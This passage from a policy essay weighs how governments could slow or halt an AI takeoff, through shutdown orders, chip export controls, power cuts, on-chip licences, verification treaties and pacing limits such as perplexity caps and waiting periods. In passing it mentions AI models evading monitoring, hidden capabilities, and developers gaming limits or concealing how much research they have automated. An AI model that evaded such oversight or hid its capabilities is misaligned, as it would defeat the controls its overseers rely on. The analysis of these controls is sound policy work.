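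The evaluators who supply the evidence may not be fully independent. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies. California's experts recommend that the state should license auditors, and suggest that it consider assigning them to companies instead of letting companies hire them.

Political abuse is a more serious objection, because a president could halt every developer except a favoured one. To prevent this, Anthropic proposes that a judge decide first. Banking law allows faster action, with court review afterwards. The OCC can issue a temporary order that takes effect as soon as the bank receives it, and the bank then has ten days to ask a court to set it aside. An AI law could do the same and also make the order expire unless a judge confirmed it. An unjustified order would still halt a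 developer for some days, but the government would not have to wait for a hearing while a dangerous system was running.

Judicial review does not help if the government refuses to act. According to Kornbluh, President Trump said in China that the United States opposes "anything to control" the technology. If both federal and state officials could order a halt, one government's refusal would not be final, but more officials could misuse the power. States would need information from third-party evaluations and incident reports to know when to order a halt, and Anthropic's draft would override some state laws on these subjects.

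## How quickly chips, power and data centres can be used as controls

Carrying out a shutdown order means stopping the chips that run the AI system. Governments can also control chips before an emergency, because developers need huge numbers of them and cannot copy them like software.

### Why compute looks governable

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues that four properties of compute make it useful for governing AI, and many later proposals build on this argument. Outsiders can detect compute, because training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips in a data centre that uses a lot of electricity. Governments can keep people from getting it, because chips are physical objects, while data, algorithms and trained models are easy to share. Officials can measure it by counting chips and operations. A few companies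 dominate the design and manufacture of AI chips and the machines that print their circuits.

Some of these controls have become more useful to governments since 2024. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* now tracks 86 sites that hold an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI also estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle own a growing share of AI compute, 71% at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. But better software has made counting computing operations less informative, and smugglers have shown that it is hard to keep chips from a determined buyer.

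### New chips and chips already running

Export controls affect the flow of new chips. The stock, meaning the chips already in data centres, keeps running.

Epoch AI found in October 2026 that the computing power added each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Total computing power tripled in 2025, according to Epoch AI. If quarterly additions keep growing 2.5-fold a year, growth in the total will slow towards the same rate, so the total is probably now growing between 2.5-fold and 3-fold a year.

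Suppose the stock grows by a factor G each year and deliveries stop for w weeks. The stock then ends up smaller than it would have been by

1 − G^(−w/52)

If the stock triples each year (G = 3), a six-week stop leaves it 12% smaller than it would have been without the stop. If it grows 2.5-fold each year (G = 2.5), the same stop leaves it 10% smaller. Across these two growth rates, a six-month stop leaves the stock 37% to 42% smaller, and a one-year stop leaves it 60% to 67% smaller.

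A single developer might not notice a six-week stop in chip deliveries. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2025, roughly four times its total a year earlier. At that rate, six weeks without deliveries would leave the company about 300,000 H100-equivalents short of its plan. But the world already had more than 15 million, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, so OpenAI could close the gap by renting about 2% of them.

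The growth model used earlier already assumes that the developer gets no new chips after full automation, so stopping deliveries on that day would not lengthen the developer's timetable. Stopping them a year earlier would matter much more, because the developer would reach full automation with well under half of the chips it had planned on.

### Export controls and smuggling

The United States can write an export rule quickly. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issue rules without asking for public comments first. In November 2026, BIS filed a rule on remote access to advanced chips that took effect three days later, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

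Earlier controls let Chinese companies rent computing power abroad that they could not import. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a new rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), requires a licence to send advanced chips to overseas data centres that supply a lot of remote computing to companies based in China and certain other countries. It also requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion, but exempts shipments to American-owned companies if the exporter meets reporting requirements.

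An administration can drop such rules just as quickly. The same document formally withdrew the Biden-era AI Diffusion Rule, which the government had never enforced. In September 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended its restrictions to certain affiliates of blacklisted companies, then suspended the change about six weeks later. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) keeps the change suspended until 10 January 2027.

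Enforcement is much slower than rule-making. US investigators suspect that Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company and once one of Nvidia's bigger customers, passed advanced chips to China. A joint statement by the Departments of Commerce and Justice (2026) gives the dates. Commerce opened an investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. In June 2025, its agents inspected Megaspeed with Singaporean police and interviewed the chief executive. Nvidia stopped selling to the company that month. Commerce put Megaspeed and six affiliated firms on its trade blacklist on 23 November 2026, 17 months after the inspection. In the growth model, 17 months is enough to go from full automation to a tenfold pace.

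Other departments could not speed up the listing. Stanciuc (2026), in *US blacklists Megaspeed*, reports that four of them had wanted it for months, but Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that "commerce has the pen". Prosecutors may have had reasons to wait, but secrecy is very unlikely to have been one, since agents had already interviewed the chief executive. Liang (2026), in *Megaspeed on US blacklist*, reports that investigations in both countries are still open. The listing makes it hard for Megaspeed to buy American chips, spare parts and updates, but it does not switch off the chips the company already has.

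Inspectors can also be fooled. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes the indictment of three men linked to the server maker Super Micro. Prosecutors allege that the men shipped the real servers to China, then showed inspectors non-working replicas with the manufacturer's labels and serial numbers. One of the men allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm.

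Because the US Bureau of Industry and Security has a small budget and outdated technology, Avellar and Grunewald favour checks that companies or outside auditors could carry out within about a year. One is to measure how long a chip takes to answer a trusted server. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond and has to go both ways, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds is at most about 1,000 kilometres away. This can reveal a smuggled chip almost immediately once it is running, but not while it is in storage, and it does not show what the chip is computing.

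The Chip Security Act would require chip tracking. In mid-November it was one of three chip security bills that Congress might add to the annual defence bill. Nvidia's trade association had called the tracking requirements potentially infeasible, but Representative Bill Foster told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately said they could meet them (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026).

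In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) objects to the bill's long deadlines. The version that a House committee passed in March gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a security mechanism on exported chips. If the bill became law at the end of December 2026, the deadline would fall three months before OpenAI's target date for an automated AI researcher. The requirement would not cover chips that stay in the United States, where most leading developers do their research.

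### Stopping chips that are already running

Governments could act on the stock much faster than on the flow, but they have prepared very little to do so. The table compares the options in the United States. The times are rough estimates, counted from when an official gives the order.

| Control | Time to take effect | Legal authority | Preparation needed | Readiness in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
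| Export limits on new chips | Days to bind, many months to change the stock | Export Control Reform Act | Inspectors and sales records | In use, with slow enforcement |
| Orders to data centre and cloud operators | Hours | No power designed for this | A list of sites, contacts and drills | Technically possible, no official procedure |
| Limits on AI research workloads | Hours to days | No power designed for this | Records of what runs on which chips | Untried |
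| Cutting electricity | Minutes, or days if a site has backup power | Emergency powers meant to protect the grid | Agreements with utilities, protection for other users | Technically simple but crude |
| Licences built into chips | Until the current licence expires | None yet | New chips or firmware, and a body to sign licences | No working prototypes of on-chip metering |

Orders to operators would need to reach only a few companies. If officials could reach the five largest owners and the leading developers, they could stop most of the chips that matter. Stopping only the right chips is harder, because the same companies host software for hospitals and banks. A cloud company knows which customer rents which chips, but not necessarily what the customer is doing with them. Chan and colleagues want governments to agree on incident procedures with data centre operators and AI companies in advance,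 including ways to pause specific AI research workloads.

The law is a bigger obstacle than the technology. The main American statute on economic emergencies requires a threat that comes largely from abroad, which would be hard to show for a takeoff inside a company in San Francisco. The pending off-switch bill would fill part of this gap, but it is aimed at developers, so it would not help much if a developer refused to obey and an independent cloud company kept its chips running.

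Limiting research workloads could slow AI progress a lot. In the growth model, the rate of progress is proportional to the number of AI researchers raised to the power λ = 1.40, so stopping half of the chips that run them would cut the pace by about 62%. The next table starts from the tenfold pace.

| Share of research chips stopped | Pace afterwards | Time left before the model diverges |
|---|---|---|
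| None | 10× | 8 weeks |
| 25% | 6.7× | 12 weeks |
| 50% | 3.8× | 22 weeks |
| 90% | 0.4× | About 4 years |

The agency in the worked example needs 18 weeks to detect a problem and enforce a full halt. That would normally be too late at this stage, but the agency would have time to finish if officials could stop half of the research chips on the first day. These figures are probably optimistic. If λ were 1, stopping half of the chips would only double the time left, to 16 weeks. A company could also relabel research as customer service, so officials would need records of its workloads from before the order.

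A government could cut off a data centre's electricity without knowing what its chips are doing. Large sites use so much power that utilities know where they are. OpenAI's data centres alone had 1.9 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025, enough for about 1.5 million American homes. But cutting grid power might not shut a site down, because many have batteries and diesel generators, and some of the largest have their own gas turbines. The existing legal powers are also meant for protecting the grid. The US energy secretary can issue emergency orders for that purpose, and a 2025 Texas law requires very large new users to install equipment that lets utilities cut them off when power runs short. A court might not accept either as a basis for stopping a dangerous AI system while the grid is working normally.

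A licence built into the chip would let officials stop it without the operator's cooperation. *Resourced Authority* (2026) describes a chip that runs only while it holds a signed licence with a compute budget and an expiry date. The chip can check the licence without a network connection. If licences lasted a week, officials could stop every such chip within seven days by not signing new ones. A delay in renewal would then stop the company's chips, as a delay in approval keeps a new drug off the market.

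Nobody can yet reliably control AI chips through mechanisms built into them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that Nvidia's H100 already has counters for operations and power use that designers could adapt, but cites an assessment that found no functional prototypes of on-chip controls. Once the technology was ready, fast growth in AI compute would help spread it. If every new chip had the mechanism and total compute kept growing 2.5- to 3-fold a year, 60–67% of all AI compute would have it after one year and 84–89% after two. Although that is quick for an industry, it is far too slow for a government that starts during a takeoff.

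### Dispersed and foreign chips

Better software also makes small groups of chips more dangerous. By the time the pace has risen tenfold in the growth model, software is about 370 times better than at the start. In the simplest reading, about 1,000 chips could then do as much as OpenAI's whole fleet at the end of 2024 (equivalent to 386,000 H100s) could have done with the original software. A data centre of 1,000 chips is much harder to spot, and a smuggled shipment of that size would matter far more than it does today. Developers could also spread their hardware over many sites. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, considers this problem serious enough to justify chip tracking, whistleblower programmes and lower registration thresholds.

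An American order would not reach foreign chips. Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, runs on the company's own Ascend chips, so neither Nvidia nor the Commerce Department could stop it. But it has only 7% of the capacity of the largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. One site is weak evidence of how much compute China has, but if Chinese developers do have much less, a short American halt would probably not let them take the lead. A long one might, especially if they also had AI systems that could improve their own software. Fear of this could make a president reluctant to order any halt.

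### Checking compliance between countries

If both countries agreed to limit AI research, each would want proof that the other was complying. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into two tasks. The first is to check that a rival's declared uses of compute are what it claims and obey the rules. The second is to check that it has no undeclared uses, whether in known data centres, in hidden ones or on chips scattered over many places.

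They describe six largely independent ways to do this:

- security features in the chips that keep a record of what they run;
- devices that intercept the data passing between chips;
- sensors that compare a data centre's power use with its declared work;
- programmes for whistleblowers;
- interviews with staff;
- ordinary intelligence work.

Countries could start using the last three with little preparation, but their effectiveness depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. They would be particularly weak in a takeoff, because automated research needs fewer people, so fewer would know about a violation. The first three rely on equipment that Baker and colleagues think countries could get round until researchers make substantial progress. Even then, both sides would have to trust the devices, and each would worry that the other might use them to steal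 its models or shut down its chips. Baker and colleagues would therefore require several parties to approve any enforcement action.

These proposals are for projects that use thousands of chips for several months. A ban on large training runs would target such projects, but a limit on research in the last weeks of a takeoff might not. To enforce such a limit, inspectors would need to have the equipment in place already and get results within days.

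Baker and colleagues point out that severe shocks, such as the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962, have sometimes led rivals to cooperate fairly quickly. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a partial ban on nuclear tests less than ten months later, in August 1963. They could already detect one another's atmospheric tests from far away, which helped. Satellites can similarly find a large data centre, but they cannot show whether the chips inside are answering customers' questions or designing the next model.

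## Whether rules made beforehand change the speed of a takeoff

The speed of a takeoff depends partly on developers' decisions, such as how many chips to use for automated research and when to use a new model to help build the next one. The case against relying on reaction takes that speed as given, but rules made beforehand could restrict these decisions and so give governments more time to react. Deliberate slowing of this kind is called "pacing". According to Noahpinion's *Should we pace AI self improvement*, the biggest question in the pacing debate is whether to curb the use of AI in designing better AI.

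### Slowing early and slowing late

In the growth model used earlier, the time left before growth diverges is 1/(k × g), where g is the current growth rate of software. A rule that halves the growth rate therefore doubles the time left. This adds about 19 months if the rule starts at full automation, but only about two months if it starts once the pace has risen tenfold, because only about two months are left by then.

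In the model, developers could halve the pace by moving 39% of their research chips to other work, such as safety research. Moving that share at the start gains ten times as much time as moving it once the pace has risen tenfold.

Early slowing would also make some reactive measures workable again. Without it, a new law that takes 51 weeks would have to be started within about seven months of full automation. If the pace were halved from the start, legislators would have about 26 months to start. Halving the pace only once it reached tenfold would leave about 17 weeks. That is slightly too short for an agency that needs 18 weeks to halt a developer, but enough for one that needs only nine because developers have to report.

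These illustrative figures assume that the stock of chips and the returns to research stay fixed and that AI does all the research. They also assume that the rule halves growth at every level of software, that every developer obeys it, and that nobody saves up discoveries to use later. Critics of pacing mostly dispute the last two assumptions.

### What the proposals would restrict

| Proposal | What it would restrict | What officials would have to measure |
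|---|---|---|
| Limit on gains per period | How much capability a developer adds in, say, a year | Capability, repeatedly and on one scale |
| Common limit on pretraining loss | Training models that predict text better than an agreed level | Prediction errors on a shared set of text |
| Waiting period | Using a new model to improve the next one | Days, and whether the model counts as new |
| Ban on recursive self-improvement | AI building better AI | How much of the research people still do |

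Chan and colleagues suggest that governments consider limiting how much capabilities can increase within a given period, but they don't propose a number. In the growth model, software becomes good enough for the tenfold pace after 17 months. A rule holding the pace at its starting level would extend that to almost 44 months, and a rule letting the pace double before capping it would extend it to about 25. Growth would never diverge under either rule.

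Such a limit needs a reliable scale. Epoch AI gives Google's Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154 on its capabilities index, with a confidence interval of 151.5 to 158.4. On Anthropic's internal index, OpenAI's GPT-4o scores 127 and its o3, released 11 months later, scores 149, according to *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. If the two scales are similar, the interval for Gemini 3 Pro covers more than three months of progress at the rate from GPT-4o to o3. Officials might be able to enforce a yearly limit with a scale this rough, but a quarterly limit would cause constant disputes.

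OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who is also a co-author of Chan and colleagues' paper, proposes a different measure. Developers first train a model to predict text (pretraining) and then improve it with reinforcement learning. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts text that it has not seen:

loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln p

Here N is the number of tokens, and p is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. Raising e to the power of the loss gives the perplexity. A perplexity of 2 means the model's average uncertainty is the same as in a choice between two equally likely tokens.

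In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) published OpenAI's figures and argued for perplexity as a shared metric. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities when the loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70 on OpenAI's test data. The post proposes a kind of if-then commitment for the whole industry, in which developers agree on a limit and do not cross it until their ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a concrete milestone.

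The limit would have to come soon to matter. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that OpenAI's pretraining loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since. A developer would take 11 months to reduce its loss from 0.70 to 0.68 at the earlier rate, but less than seven weeks at the new one.

A model's loss at least reflects better algorithms, which a compute threshold misses. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR employee who prefers loss to compute for this reason. But *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) gives three reasons why a limit on loss alone would work badly.

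A limit based on pretraining loss would ignore the capability a model gains from reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 on Anthropic's index, 12 points below o3, so the limit would have stopped the weaker model first. A company could also change its training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays just as capable. A limit on pretraining would also push companies towards reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may carry a greater risk of misalignment. 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic has evidence that flawed training environments contributed to some recent incidents.

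Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give an extreme example of gaming a perplexity limit. A model that never produces the letter Z would have infinite perplexity on ordinary text, yet could be extremely capable. Auditors would notice that trick, but probably not every subtler one. They would have to read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model further to bring out abilities the company had hidden.

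Comparing companies is a smaller problem. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word, which makes its loss per token look lower. Officials could measure loss per character instead, and Larsen and colleagues think a third party could easily build a shared test.

Larsen and colleagues still support the limit as a first standard that companies could improve. They worry that reinforcement learning may already be enough to turn existing pretrained models into superhuman AI researchers, so a lasting slowdown would need other limits too. Kaplan would also track a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* suggests also measuring how a company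 divides its compute between different kinds of work.

An agreement between countries would need similar measures. Chan and colleagues cite the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A* (2026), which Larsen and Lifland co-wrote, on ways to verify agreements on the pace of AI and to deter other countries from scaling up automated research.

### The waiting period and the bans

Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants a rule that acts directly on the feedback loop. In September, he called for slower capability gains so that work on preventing risks could keep up (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, proposes principles for legislation, including a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement. According to Parekh, the law would make a developer wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve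 the next one. Amodei also wants thresholds above which a developer could not train or deploy a model without matching gains in safety and security.

Anthropic is voluntarily trying a 14-day wait, during which it can still use the new model for safety and security work. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reports that the company is also delaying its next model by at least six weeks, although no specific incident prompted this.

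The growth model gives a rough estimate of how much delay the wait could cause. If each new model doubles the quality of the software, developers would have to wait eight times before the software was good enough for the tenfold pace. If research also stops completely during each wait, 14-day waits would delay that point by almost four months, and waits of 60 to 90 days would delay it by 16 to 24 months.

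Those are upper limits, because staff and older models would keep working during the waits. A developer could also train fewer models and make each one a bigger improvement. If each model made the software four times better, there would be half as many waits, but society would face the large jumps that Ord warns about. Still, a fixed wait is useful because, unlike a percentage cut, it has a proportionally larger effect when progress is faster. A 14-day wait adds only a tenth to the time the first software doubling takes, but roughly doubles that time at the tenfold pace.

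In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) thinks a wait of 14 days per generation of Claude is hopelessly short. Häggström assumes that six more generations would follow once recursive self-improvement takes off, so the waits would total 12 weeks. The essay compares Amodei to a driver in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 km/h to 85 when the only safe choice is to stop.

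Others want the law to make developers stop. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced AI development. The magazine *Reason* objected that it would criminalise AI that already exists. In November, Casar said a narrower ban, on recursive self-improvement, was a priority for the next Congress. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Miotti (2026) argues against waiting for another warning shot before prohibiting superintelligence.

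A ban on recursive self-improvement has to define how much help from AI is too much. Few people would call Anthropic's automation so far a closed loop. A law that reserved 10% of the tasks for people would still allow the 100-fold rise in research capacity from the earlier example, so it would prevent runaway growth but not very fast growth. Compliance would also be hard to check. Even with access to private data, METR found that much of the evidence about Anthropic's acceleration had several plausible interpretations.

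Kaplan agrees that developers must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight. So the company and the supporters of a ban disagree mainly about where to set the limit, and about whether developers should stop before they reach it or slow down as they approach it.

### How a limit could speed a takeoff up

A pause can leave developers with an overhang, a stock of unused resources that they put to use all at once when the pause ends. The earlier model can reproduce this effect if the supply of research chips grows 2.5- to 3-fold a year instead of staying fixed. With that growth and no pause, the model diverges about ten months after full automation.

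Suppose developers stop all AI research for the first year after full automation but keep installing chips. They restart with 2.5 to 3 times as many chips, and the model diverges three to four months later. The pause delays divergence by about six months, to month 15 or 16, but once research restarts, people have only three or four months to react instead of ten.

Better algorithms can accumulate too. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes Anthropic's warning that companies under a pretraining limit could spend the time finding better ways to train. Larsen and colleagues add that rivals might steal these unused discoveries, or a company that broke the limit could catch up with the old trend very quickly.

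Defenders of a slowdown reply that an overhang makes it harmful only if the faster progress afterwards does more harm than the extra time did good. Governments could lift the limit gradually or keep it permanently. Larsen and colleagues would also restrict research on better pretraining algorithms. If governments paused chip deliveries along with the research, the year's pause in the example would delay divergence by the full 12 months. The value of the extra time depends on what people do with it. If they use it to set up an agency with access and the power to order a halt, even a six-month delay could matter more than the overhang. If they only wait, they may end up worse off.

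A second danger is that the most careful developers slow down and the work moves to less careful ones. According to Parekh, the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so a company that waited 90 days alone could lose its lead after one model. This is a better argument for a law that covers all the leading developers than against slowing down at all. Amodei's principles would apply to every company at or near the frontier. Smaller developers would be exempt, but they have too few chips to take over the work until better software reduces the number they need.

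Such a law could also protect whoever is ahead when it takes effect. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to letting the industry police itself and points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei called for a slowdown. Anthropic's lead is a reason to let somebody else set the limit, though it doesn't make Amodei's argument wrong. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts the strategy of staying in front to set a good example, because a company that races to superintelligence pushes its rivals to race too.

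The third danger is that developers will rush to finish before the limit applies, as some forest owners rushed to cut their trees. A limit per period could cause a smaller rush at the end of each period, because developers would lose any allowance they hadn't used. Legislators could let them carry some of it over, though a large balance would become another overhang. A long delay before the rule starts is worse. In the growth model with fixed chips, a rule that halved the pace but took effect 18 months after full automation would add only about a month. Legislators could avoid much of this problem by starting the rule when developers reach a stated level of automation rather than on a set date, but developers would then have a reason to hide how much they had automated.

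### Would China slow down too?

People who doubt that China would match American restraint point first to how hard any agreement would be. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* describes Anthropic's proposal as an extremely complex form of arms control. It quotes Anthropic's view that a meaningful slowdown would need several well-resourced developers in several countries to agree. China could sign an agreement and then continue in secret, and inspectors cannot yet reliably tell what a data centre's chips are doing. A country that is behind also has a special reason to cheat, because it could catch up while the leader waits.

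Being behind could also make China more willing to agree. If the United States went through a takeoff first, China might never catch up, so a limit that both sides kept could be better for it than losing the race. Its government has its own reasons to fear uncontrolled AI, as Senator Gallego suggested at the September hearing. China already makes companies register public AI services and assess their security. However, those rules exempt systems not offered to the public, so they are little evidence of whether China would restrict research inside its own companies.

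The United States and China have taken a few small steps toward cooperating on AI. In 2024, they agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and Amodei's second essay welcomes a new hotline for reporting AI incidents. Neither step slows AI research, so neither is much evidence that China would accept a limit that does.

Amodei argues that the American lead leaves room for reasonable precautions, even if China can't be trusted. He rejects a full pause, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He would negotiate with China while tightening export controls, and he supports the MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security acts, three bills on chip exports. Mowshowitz agrees that the United States is far enough ahead to be careful. According to Parekh, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has argued the opposite side on China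 all year. Nvidia would lose sales under tighter controls, and Anthropic would gain from a lasting lead over Chinese rivals. Tighter controls might also make China less willing to negotiate.

How much the United States could slow down alone depends on its lead, which Parekh, summarizing Amodei, puts at rarely more than six to twelve months. A six-week delay would use up between 12% and 23% of that. In the growth model, if American developers halved their pace from full automation onward, they would diverge 19 months later. A rival that started a year behind, with as many chips and no limit on its pace, would diverge seven months before them. If they waited until the tenfold pace to slow down, they would stay ahead but delay divergence by only two months.

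If the rival had half as many chips, it would need about 50 months from full automation instead of 19, unless it stole the leader's software. American developers could then halve their pace from the start and still be well ahead, even if China refused to slow down.
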